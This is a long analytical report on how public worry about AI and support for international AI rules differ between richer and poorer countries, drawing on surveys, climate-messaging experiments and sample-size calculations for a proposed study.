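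Wording adds to the uncertainty. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers. Translation creates such differences even when a pollster uses the same questionnaire in every country. In English, "concerned" can mean frightened or just interested. A translator has to choose between these meanings, and fewer respondents will probably pick a word closer to "frightened".

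People in some countries are also readier to agree with whatever an interviewer or questionnaire puts to them. Ipsos measures agreement with statements, so this tendency can inflate its figures. Suppose that in two countries 40% of people who consider the statements carefully are nervous about AI and 40% are excited. In one of the countries, though, a fifth of people agree with everything. Both of its figures would rise to

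20% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%

If people in one country were 12 points more likely than people in another to agree with any survey statement, their country would look 12 points more nervous about AI and also 12 points more excited. Subtracting one answer from the other removes most of this distortion. In Britain, nervousness exceeded excitement by 33 points in 2026, while excitement was slightly ahead on average across all 32 countries, so Britain's anxiety does not come only from how readily people agree. Pew largely avoids the problem by asking which of the two feelings is stronger.

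### Poorer countries that worry, and richer ones that don't

Brazil is the clearest lower-income exception. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2025 survey and 52% in 2026, as many as in the United States. Concern has grown especially among young Brazilians. Yet in Public First's poll, Brazil was among the countries where people were most hopeful about what AI would do for society.

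A Brazilian could give both answers without contradicting herself if she thinks AI will help the country but dislikes having more of it in her own life. The samples may also differ, because Pew's interviewers can reach poorer Brazilians who rarely join survey panels. Asking the same people both questions would show which explanation is better. Until someone does, any claim that Brazilians are optimistic or pessimistic about AI reflects the choice of survey as much as Brazilian opinion.

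The Philippines is a similar puzzle. It had the highest concern in the International Social Survey Programme, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic. That optimism is best documented in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, and it is about AI in general. The International Social Survey Programme asked Filipinos about specific risks, such as losing jobs to AI and trusting it with their physical safety in driverless cars. Filipinos could be optimistic about AI in general and still worry about these risks.

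Among high-income countries, South Korea and Israel show little net concern about AI in Pew's surveys, and Singapore is persistently positive in Public First's. The Melbourne researchers found relatively high trust and acceptance in three other advanced economies, Norway, Switzerland and Latvia. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that richer countries are generally more pessimistic, but that the most optimistic countries have little in common and differ in income, geography and politics.

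### Why people in poorer countries might be more hopeful

The most popular explanation for lower concern in poorer countries is that people there expect to gain more from AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which discusses its 2025 survey, links excitement about AI to a country's economic outlook. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones.

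South Korea is hard to reconcile with this. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet excited South Koreans outnumbered concerned ones. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%, so Nigerians' hopes must rest largely on something other than employment, perhaps better schools, medical care or business opportunities.

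British workers don't fit the explanation well either. Only 22% expect AI to replace them in their current job within five years, compared with 35% across Ipsos's 32 countries, yet Britons are more nervous than average. Fear for the country's economy could still contribute to their nervousness, since only 18% think AI will improve it. To test the explanation, researchers would need to check whether, within Nigeria or Britain, people who expect to benefit are less worried. Even if they are, the cause could run the other way, because people who already like AI may be more willing to believe it will make them richer.

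Experience with AI is an even weaker explanation for the difference between richer and poorer countries. The Melbourne study associates greater use of AI in emerging economies with greater trust, which suggests that familiarity reassures people. Gallup found nearly the reverse. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Sampling may explain the disagreement. If online panels in poorer countries over-represent people who use AI, respondents there will appear both more experienced with AI and less worried about it, whether or not experience calms people. Among individual Americans in 2023, frequent users were more worried about extinction than less frequent users.

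Trust in institutions fits some of the exceptions better than income does. Singapore is rich, but it is in Southeast Asia, where people tend to trust their governments to regulate AI and to be optimistic about it. Britons are more suspicious, and 38% trust AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with an average of 55% across the countries Ipsos surveyed. But trusting AI is close to the same attitude as liking it, so a link between the two explains little. A better test would measure general trust in the courts or the civil service before people hear anything about AI. Pollsters would also have to allow for people who praise their government because they are wary of criticising it to a stranger.

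People in English-speaking countries are very anxious about AI, but Italians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey. Morning Consult's claim that distrust of AI is "almost entirely concentrated" in the English-speaking developed world is therefore too strong as a description of concern. Media coverage might explain the anxiety in English-speaking countries, although English-language news also circulates widely in Nigeria, India and Singapore, whose people are among the more positive about AI.

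Data from CARMA, a media-monitoring company, could be used to test roughly whether public opinion is gloomier where coverage is gloomier. CARMA evaluated 6,006 articles from 45 markets, published between January and June 2026, and polled people in 19 of the markets. Most of the polls had only 300 respondents, so their results have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. A correlation also wouldn't show that coverage shapes opinion, since editors might be following their readers.

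Concern may also differ between countries because people in some have heard more about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France said they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Fewer Kenyans may worry simply because fewer have heard the arguments for concern. But in 2026 the share who had heard a lot was still higher in Japan than in the United States, and Japan did not appear among the most concerned countries.

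All of these explanations therefore rest on correlations, mostly across a few dozen countries that differ in many ways. Researchers could test the effect of experience directly by giving randomly chosen people in, say, Kenya and Germany free access to an AI model, then comparing their concern a few months later with that of people who had not yet received access.

National wealth changes too slowly to explain some recent shifts in opinion about AI. In Public First's 2024 poll, 39% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 34% thought it would make it worse. By 2026 the figures were 31% and 40% (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Opinion in poorer countries can also change quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Indians who say AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

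## Whether warnings work differently in richer and poorer countries

Canadians worry about AI more than Nigerians do, but that doesn't show which group a warning would influence more. To find out, researchers would have to show a catastrophe warning to randomly chosen people in both countries and compare the treatment effects. No published experiment seems to have done this across income groups, or even tested such a warning in a single lower-income country.

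### Where the experiments have taken place

Researchers have tested catastrophe warnings on Americans, Britons and the Dutch. The Existential Risk Observatory noted in 2023, after its American and Dutch study, that research in other countries could be valuable. Larger international experiments on AI have also covered only rich countries. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), for example, questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a polarising political issue.

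The closest study from lower-income countries is about jobs. *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (Scartascini, 2025) describes an online experiment with 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, all upper-middle-income countries. A quarter read an alarming headline saying that automation could eliminate up to 60% of current jobs. A second group read that change would be gradual, a third read that AI would mostly replace pointless jobs, and a control group read no headline. Everyone then chose what the government should do if AI reduced the need for human labour.

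Scartascini registered the experiment in August 2025, and no results seem to have appeared. Even if they do, they could not show whether the alarming headline made people more worried, because he asked people whether AI might replace their job before they saw any headline. The experiment does show that researchers can add an AI experiment to an established survey in lower-income countries. In China, Zhang tested messages about AI risks under different names, but that experiment has no published results either.

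The studies from rich countries show that a warning can change some people's answers, and they give hints about which people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, at Harvard, newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the danger most. Even if newcomers everywhere react more strongly, warnings could be only slightly more effective in countries where fewer people have heard about AI.

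Suppose a warning has a standardised effect of 0.10 on people who have heard a lot about AI and 0.20 on everyone else, in every country. In Pew's 2025 survey, as IT-Online reports, 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya. The average effects would be:

Japan: 0.53 × 0.10 + 0.47 × 0.20 ≈ 0.15

Kenya: 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.20 ≈ 0.19

These two countries were at opposite ends of Pew's range, yet the effects differ by only 0.04. An American experiment could supply estimates to replace the made-up 0.10 and 0.20. But the comparison also depends on Kenyan newcomers reacting like American ones, which that experiment could not show.

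### A climate message in 27 countries

The best parallels come from research on climate change. One is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media and mailing lists, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second read this and also that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

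| Outcome | Standardised effect of the 97% message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

An effect of 0.05 on worry is very small. If answers follow a bell curve, about 52% of the people who read the message would be more worried than the average person who did not read it.

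The evidence on whether this effect differed between countries is mixed. One statistical test strongly favoured an effect that was the same everywhere. A separate estimate put the standard deviation of the effect across countries at 0.07, with an interval from 0 to 0.21, so the message could have worked several times better in some countries than in others. Većkalov and colleagues say that they can't draw definitive conclusions about variation between countries. They tested whether two cultural traits, individualism and acceptance of unequal power, could explain it, and found no convincing evidence for either.

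By the World Bank's current classification, 6,623 of the experiment's participants lived in 15 high-income countries and 3,904 in 12 lower-income ones. Comparing the 97% message with the control uses only two of the three experimental groups. With those numbers, the experiment would reliably detect a difference in the message's effect between richer and poorer countries only if it were about 0.14 or larger, almost three times the entire effect on worry. The results are therefore compatible with equal effects in both sets of countries and with no effect in the lower-income ones.

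The participants were also unrepresentative of their countries. Across the sample, 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas. In Egypt, 96% had a degree, and in India, 98% lived in urban areas. None of the 27 countries was in the World Bank's low-income group.

The experiment is more informative about individuals. The message corrected people's beliefs about the scientific consensus most when they had been unfamiliar with it, which supports the prediction that people with less prior exposure react more. But the people who had underestimated the consensus most did not clearly become more worried than others.

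Većkalov and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted about trust. People who trusted climate scientists less revised their estimates of the consensus more, apparently because their initial estimates were lower and had more room to rise. In countries where people trust scientists, they may already have accepted what scientists say, so a new message may change their views less. Trust might still make warnings about AI more persuasive, because many people have not yet heard what scientists think about it.

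### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

A second climate experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 ways of encouraging people to take climate change seriously, including a frightening message. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The countries included the Gambia, Sudan and Uganda, all in the low-income group.

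The message most like a catastrophe warning described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It increased the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But it also led people to do less work on a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. No message raised average belief or policy support by more than 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

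Fatigue may explain part of the fall in tree planting, since the messages that reduced it also took the longest. The result is still a reason not to measure only what people say they would share, because an AI warning might spread widely without leading anyone to make much effort in response.

Vlasceanu and colleagues come closest to directly answering whether messages work differently in rich and poor countries. They report that the best messages had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other Western, educated, rich countries than in the world as a whole. This suggests that messages work less well in lower-income countries, perhaps because psychologists developed most of them with American and European volunteers.

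There are reasons to treat that as only a hint. It compares participants in Western countries with all participants, not richer countries with poorer ones. About three-quarters of the participants lived in high-income countries, so a message that worked well there was likely to be among the best overall. The sample was also split 12 ways, so comparing one message with the control would reliably detect a gap between income groups only if it were about 0.13 or more. The raw data are public, so other researchers could pool several messages and compare the results by income.

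Results for single countries are even less reliable. The message about scientific consensus increased support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and reduced it by 5% in Canada, though both are high-income countries. Romania had 411 participants, or about 34 for each message. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 10 points in either direction.

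Different starting levels also make countries hard to compare. In Kenya 93% of people were willing to share climate information, compared with 18% in Latvia. The doom-and-gloom message could not have raised the Kenyan figure by 12 points, however persuasive Kenyans found it, so a researcher who compared the two countries might wrongly conclude that Kenyans are harder to persuade.

### Trust in scientists across 68 countries

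One prediction was that a scientist's warning would have more effect in lower-income countries if people there trust scientists more. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) offers little support for that prediction. The study surveyed 71,922 people online and measured trust with 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, concern for others and openness. The average was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trust was not low in any country.

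Unlike earlier surveys, Cologna and colleagues found no clear pattern of lower trust in scientists in Latin America and Africa. They did find low trust in countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan. Trust was slightly higher in countries with more income inequality, though unequal countries are not necessarily poor. In some countries with more perceived corruption, trust in scientists ranked considerably higher than trust in the national government. Warnings from scientists might therefore be more persuasive there than warnings from ministers.

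These averages are hard to compare between countries. Cologna and colleagues found that their 12 questions measured the same four qualities in each country, but that a score of 4 did not necessarily indicate the same amount of trust. They also ran the survey only in English or French in some countries where most people speak other languages, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, so their samples there probably included too many educated people.

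The survey asked about scientists in general, and Walter and colleagues found that Americans trust AI scientists less. The size of that difference in other countries is unknown. Trust could also weaken a warning's effect, because people who strongly trust AI developers may assume that the developers will solve the problem they describe.

### How AI differs from climate change

The climate messages worked by correcting an underestimate. Participants in the 27-country experiment initially thought that about 85% of climate scientists agreed, when the true figure was 97%. No comparable figure exists for AI catastrophe. In the survey that Scientific American criticised, AI researchers' median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was only about 5%. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most over the next five years, and the most popular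 choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

A truthful message about AI experts would therefore have to report a divided profession or a modest probability. Even agreement among a large majority may not be enough. In the 27-country experiment, telling people that 88% of climate scientists see a crisis did not increase their worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues offer two explanations: people had already guessed that figure fairly accurately, or the remaining 12% was enough dissent to weaken the message. If the second is right, the disagreement that Field documents among AI experts would weaken a warning much more.

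Many of the people who warn about AI also earn their living from it, whereas climate scientists don't earn theirs from fossil fuels. GovAI, reviewing earlier surveys, describes public trust in technology companies as low to middling. This could matter more in lower-income countries, where the companies are nearly always foreign. The climate experiments can't test this because their messages cited scientists or named no speaker.

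Climate campaigners also have the advantage of local examples. In the 63-country experiment, the message that raised belief most described recent natural disasters in people's own region. No region has had an AI catastrophe, so warnings about one have to rely on argument.

Warnings may be able to change views on AI more than views on climate change. Average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was already 86 out of 100, while many people have much less settled views on AI. The effect on worry about AI could therefore be larger than the 0.05 found for climate worry. Hoes and Gilardi probably found a larger effect with their headlines, though they measured what people thought AI was capable of, not how worried they were.

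### How many people, and how many countries

A study's power is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Together these standards put the number 7.85 into the formula for sample size. To detect a standardised effect of 0.15 with two equal groups, researchers need a total of

4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 1,400 people

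Suppose they want to know whether the effect is 0.15 in high-income countries and 0.075 in lower-income ones. The gap they have to detect is then 0.075, and they need

16 × 7.85 ÷ 0.075² ≈ 22,300 people

That is 16 times as many. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. The number quadruples again because there are now four groups, and chance affects each group's average. Each set of countries has a warned group and a control group. The total is about twice the number of people Hoes and Gilardi recruited across all three of their studies. To detect a gap of 0.04, as in the example of Japan and Kenya, researchers would need nearly 80,000 people.

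A sample of 22,300 people would be enough only if warnings had the same effect in every country within an income group. If the effect also varies for reasons unrelated to income, the number of countries limits what researchers can learn. With 11,150 people in Germany and 11,150 in Kenya, a researcher could measure quite well how the effect differs between the two countries. But they also differ in language, religion, age, media and much else, and interviewing more people in either country wouldn't show whether income or one of these other differences was responsible.

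The table shows how many people a study would need to detect a gap of 0.075 between income groups. The last column assumes that the effect varies between countries in the same income group with a standard deviation of 0.07, the estimate for climate worry.

| Countries in each income group | People needed if only income matters | People needed if countries also vary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,300 | No number is enough |
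| 15 | 22,300 | About 253,000 |
| 20 | 22,300 | About 71,000 |
| 30 | 22,300 | About 41,000 |

Adding countries helps far more than adding people. With ten countries in each group, a few unusual ones could create or hide a gap between the groups even if the researchers measured every country perfectly. The 0.07 figure is very uncertain, so a pilot study should estimate it for AI before the full experiment.

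### A study that could settle the matter

A reasonable study would survey about 71,000 people in total, across twenty countries in each income group. The 68-country survey on trust was almost the same size, so this scale is realistic, but that survey was online and this one could not be online everywhere.

The lower-income group should include several of the poorest countries and should not rely heavily on China, which is close to leaving it. China's income per person was $14,230, $145 below the high-income threshold, according to Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group*. Researchers should therefore also analyse income in dollars, so that the result doesn't depend on which side of the threshold one country falls. Choosing neighbours with different incomes and a shared language, such as Chile and Peru, would also help. The study could show that warnings work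 better in one group of countries, but it could not prove that income is the reason, because income goes together with schooling, internet access and much else, and nobody can assign it at random.

Half the people in each country would read a short warning, and the other half would read a text about AI of the same length that doesn't mention danger. To test whether the messenger matters, the researchers would randomly attribute the warning to a scientist from the reader's own country, a foreign scientist, a foreign executive, or no one. The main comparison would include everyone who read the warning, whichever version they saw. Each version would have about 4,400 readers in each income group, enough to detect a messenger effect of about 0.06 if that effect doesn't vary much between countries.

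The two scientists would have to be real people who endorse the text, because inventing a Kenyan professor would deceive participants. They should also be about equally well known, because comparing Geoffrey Hinton with an obscure local scientist would measure the effect of fame as well as nationality.

Translation needs as much care as sampling. In the 27-country experiment, one researcher translated each questionnaire and another translated it back into English. The team then compared the two English versions and tested the translation on about five local people. An AI study could use the same method with more pretesting, and run in languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Hindi as well as English. In countries where many people are offline, interviewers would have to visit them, as they did for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

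Both climate teams defend their use of cheaper samples by citing research in which samples of volunteers produced accurate estimates of average treatment effects. That defence works when the people left out would react like the people included. It is weakest here, because online surveys in poor countries probably miss the people who have heard least about AI, and prior exposure is one of the main reasons to expect warnings to work differently.

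Before the warning, participants would say how much they had heard about AI, how far they trusted scientists and whether they expected to gain from AI. Researchers could then test the rival explanations by comparing thousands of people within each country instead of 40 national averages. To hide the study's purpose, researchers could borrow from the 27-country experiment, which led participants to expect one of 20 news topics and asked them a question about the film *Dune 2* before the final questions.

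Afterwards everyone would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, say how worried they were, and rank AI against other problems. They could also choose to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator or, where that would be risky or pointless, doing a task that earns money for a charity.

The researchers would survey both groups again a month later. If only six in ten people answered, the study would have to start with about 118,000 people to keep its statistical power in the second round. More people might drop out in lower-income countries, where phone numbers change often, so the researchers would need to check whether those who stayed resembled those who left.

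A smaller study would still be useful. An experiment with 1,400 people in Kenya or Indonesia could detect an effect of 0.15 in that country, and it would apparently provide the first estimate of a catastrophe warning's effect anywhere outside the rich world.

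## Public support for international AI rules, and what would make them legitimate

Supporting an AI rule is different from considering the rule-maker legitimate, so a warning could worry Kenyans and Germans equally and still leave them divided over who should make the rules. A Kenyan might want independent experts to test every powerful AI model but deny that a committee of rich governments has any right to order the tests. A German might think the tests pointless but accept them because her government had a fair say.

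Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy Politics*, argue that legitimacy matters especially for international organisations because few of them can force anyone to comply. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund, whose weak legitimacy has often made countries slower to carry out the economic reforms it prescribes. An AI treaty would face the same problem when it required a government to turn away a profitable data centre. Most polls on AI rules measure only whether people agree with a policy, not whether they would accept a rule they disliked.

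### A choice between rules in seven countries

The best evidence on what people in both richer and poorer countries want from AI rules comes from a conjoint experiment. In an experiment of this kind, people choose between policies whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and chose one from every pair. The proposals differed in three ways:

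| Feature | More popular option | Less popular option | Gap in how often people chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting people's safety against AI harms | Strengthening innovation | 12 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | About 3 points |
| Level | International | National | About 3 points |

A gap of 12 points means that people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. But in roughly 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. Where the purposes differed, the share who chose safety was about

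(56 − 0.43 × 50) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 61%

The same calculation gives about 53% for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg are right that people preferred international rules on average, but the majority is narrow. Few people seem to have strongly opposed the less popular options, since even these had average ratings above the middle of a seven-point scale.

The average also hides a split between countries:

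| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but possibly by chance | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | International |
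| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | International |

The public in three of the four lower-income countries preferred international rules, but the public in the two countries that lead in AI did not. No agreement on the most advanced systems could work without those two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences also follow their country's competitive position. A South African, for example, gives up little by sharing control over an industry based mostly in California and China, and gains some influence over it.

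Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for rules developed by government authorities, but people in the other three lower-income countries were less keen on government control. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with earlier research in which people looked to alternatives where the state was poorly equipped to do a job.

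The Indian result needs particular caution. The survey was online, and 58% of the Indian sample had a high level of education while 5% had a low one. To correct for this, the survey company counted some people's answers as if about 17 people had given them. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Across the seven countries, people who passed it had slightly stronger preferences.

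### Worry changes what people want from rules more than who should make them

Before seeing any proposals, people in the seven-country experiment said whether they considered AI an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw it as a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. The two groups hardly differed in their choice between international and national rules.

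Views on sovereignty mattered far more for that choice. People who thought their country should work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules. People who disagreed had almost no such preference. A warning that makes American nationalists more afraid of AI may therefore make them want stricter American rules rather than international ones.

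The experiment didn't randomly vary how worried people were, so it doesn't rule out that a catastrophe warning would increase support for international rules. People preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing, perhaps because they can see that weapons threaten other countries. A warning that explained how an AI catastrophe would spread across borders might also increase support, but none of the proposals in the experiment mentioned a catastrophe.

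An older survey also shows that people can support rules for AI without being especially worried about it. In 2023, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation polled nine high-income countries. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. In Pew's later surveys, however, South Koreans were among the least concerned about AI in daily life. Most people in all nine countries also wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The poll is more than three years old, so it is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring change.

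### Who people want to write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify whether "international" meant a treaty written in Washington or one written by the whole United Nations (UN). For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024 to choose between international agreements on AI. The agreements differed in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how they would be enforced and which problem they covered.

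The number of countries mattered most, and people favoured agreements that included as many as possible. They preferred the UN to write the agreement rather than the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together, and they wanted some means of enforcement. These results are harder to check than those of the seven-country experiment because they come from conference slides, and no full article seems to have appeared. If they hold up, many people who would reject an agreement written by a rival power might accept nearly the same text from a broad group of countries.

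Trust in particular powers to regulate AI varies widely by country. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 48% did not. In Nigeria, India and Kenya, at least six in ten trusted it. These figures count against the assumption that people in poorer countries resent American leadership on AI. But they don't show that Kenyans think the United States has the right to regulate AI on Kenya's behalf, because people can trust a foreign government to be competent without wanting it to govern them.

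Fathom's survey report *AI Governance* found that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence dropped sharply when the question said explicitly that the United States would give up some control. A poll that doesn't mention this loss of control probably overstates how much support a real treaty would have.

### How elites change an institution's legitimacy

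Scientists' warnings are mainly about the technology. Dellmuth and Tallberg ran five survey experiments to test the effects of elite statements about bodies that make international rules, such as the UN, the IMF and the World Trade Organization.

In one experiment in January 2015, nearly 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States were randomly assigned to read either nothing or a short statement about an international organisation. The speaker was a non-governmental organisation (NGO), the organisation's member governments or the organisation itself. The statement praised or criticised either how democratic the organisation was or how well it solved problems. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

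Praise raised confidence by 0.24 points on average, and criticism lowered it by 0.28. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is plausible for such a scale, these are standardised effects of around 0.1. The effects are small, but people had read only a sentence or two. Praise from NGOs and governments could raise confidence in an organisation, but an organisation's praise for itself had no detectable effect.

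Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism works better than praise. This experiment is weak evidence for that, since the two effects differ by only 0.04 points. The statistical test they report compares people who read praise with people who read criticism. Because the two messages pushed confidence in opposite directions, these groups would differ even if the messages were equally powerful.

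They also found that messages from political parties changed people's confidence in the UN and NATO in the United States, but had little effect in Germany, where the main parties are closer together. Elites had more influence over opinions of organisations that people had argued about less in the past. A new AI agency might therefore gain or lose legitimacy quickly, because few people would have a settled view of it, though many would if it belonged to the UN.

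When the UN General Assembly voted in February 2026 on the members of a new scientific panel on AI, the American representative called the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. If the experiments are a good guide, the panel can't repair the damage from such criticism by describing its own merits, and would need other governments and NGOs to speak up for it.

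Scientists' approval might make an AI agency more legitimate, since many people consider scientists more impartial than governments. But none of the experiments used scientists or technology executives as speakers, so nobody knows whether Geoffrey Hinton's approval, for example, would have this effect. A scientist who is persuasive about the danger may be much less persuasive about which institution should deal with it.

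### The objection that rich countries have set the agenda

Most of the best-known people who warn about AI catastrophe live in rich countries, and many of the institutions they want to strengthen are there too. Critics argue that rules built around their fears would leave out what people elsewhere need most: access to AI, help developing their own, and protection from the harm AI already causes.

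Governments of lower-income countries made the more practical parts of this case at the UN in February 2026. China's representative asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and systems, as a "core issue". Iran's said the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Uruguay, a high-income country speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for rules that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

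Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the UN scientific panel. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), she warns that humanity will miss out on AI's potential benefits if it stays on its present course, because the forces driving the technology will not deliver them. On this view, most Filipinos could gain nothing from a company's models even if the company made them perfectly controllable.

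One proposal shows why the objection has force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee these models and could pause their development. In early 2025 the paper listed such institutes, or similar bodies, in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If the network included only these members, officials whom no Brazilian had helped choose could order a company in São Paulo to stop developing a model. The paper also leaves global inequality and the labour market outside its scope, though it acknowledges their importance.

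The governments quoted above asked for a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. Both requests are compatible with taking extinction seriously, and none of these governments called catastrophe warnings a distraction. *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*, from the London-based Tony Blair Institute, similarly warns that a debate focused on richer countries could widen the gap in who benefits from AI.

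### Whether the replies succeed

Scholefield and colleagues argue that AI-related harms can't be kept within one country's borders. A pandemic started with the help of AI would reach Uganda even if nobody there used AI, and human extinction would affect every country. If they are right, preventing a catastrophe is as much in Ugandans' interest as in Canadians'.

People in lower-income countries therefore have a stake in the outcome, but how much they should give up for it depends partly on how far a slowdown would reduce the risk. Suppose a country of 100 million people has a health minister who believes that slowing AI down would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. That would save one million lives in her country on average. She also expects that 200,000 people there would die because the delay held back better diagnosis. On those figures she should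 support the slowdown. If she thinks it would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 100,000 lives on average, half the number lost to the delay.

Specialists' and forecasters' estimates of the danger differ by about a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse her decision. The harm would cross borders in both cases. Faster progress may also benefit her country more than Canada, where most people can already see a doctor. The reply even strengthens one part of the objection, because people who would die in a catastrophe have a good claim to a say in preventing it.

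Another reply is that safety is popular well beyond rich countries. The seven-country experiment supports this for Brazil and South Africa, and weakly for India. But its participants judged proposals about workplaces, policing and warfare, in which safety meant protecting people from "AI harms". A Brazilian who chose safety may have been thinking of facial recognition that leads the police to the wrong man. Such answers are evidence against the idea that poorer countries want innovation whatever the risk, but they show little about whether people there want their governments to work on the risks of superintelligence.

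Headlines about extinction did not generally make Americans and Britons less worried about present harms, which also helps the case of those who warn of catastrophe. But a small country may have only a handful of people to send to every negotiation on AI. If the first three meetings are about computing thresholds, its expert on access to medicine may have no relevant meeting to attend.

The most effective reply is to change the agenda, and the UN has partly done so. According to Xinhua, its scientific panel's preliminary report covers health, education, agriculture, the economy and human rights as well as security. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel with Ressa, a Filipino journalist. He said at the report's release that science currently can't guarantee that AI won't cause "catastrophic harm". The announcement thus included both his fear of losing control of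 AI and her fear that its benefits will go elsewhere. It is much less certain that both fears will shape any eventual rules.

### Where lower-income countries have a voice

Four main international processes deal with the risks of advanced AI. None of them can make binding rules, but they influence which problems governments discuss and whose evidence they use.

| Process | Part played by lower-income countries | Latest status |
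|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 17 of 40 members, including a co-chair from the Philippines | Preliminary report in July 2026; members serve until February 2029 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | El Salvador co-chaired preparations for the first meeting with Estonia | First meeting in July 2026; new co-chairs are preparing the second |
| AI summits | High-income countries hosted the first three; India hosted the fourth | New Delhi summit in February 2026 |
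| International AI Safety Report | Among 33 contributing countries | First full report in January 2025 |

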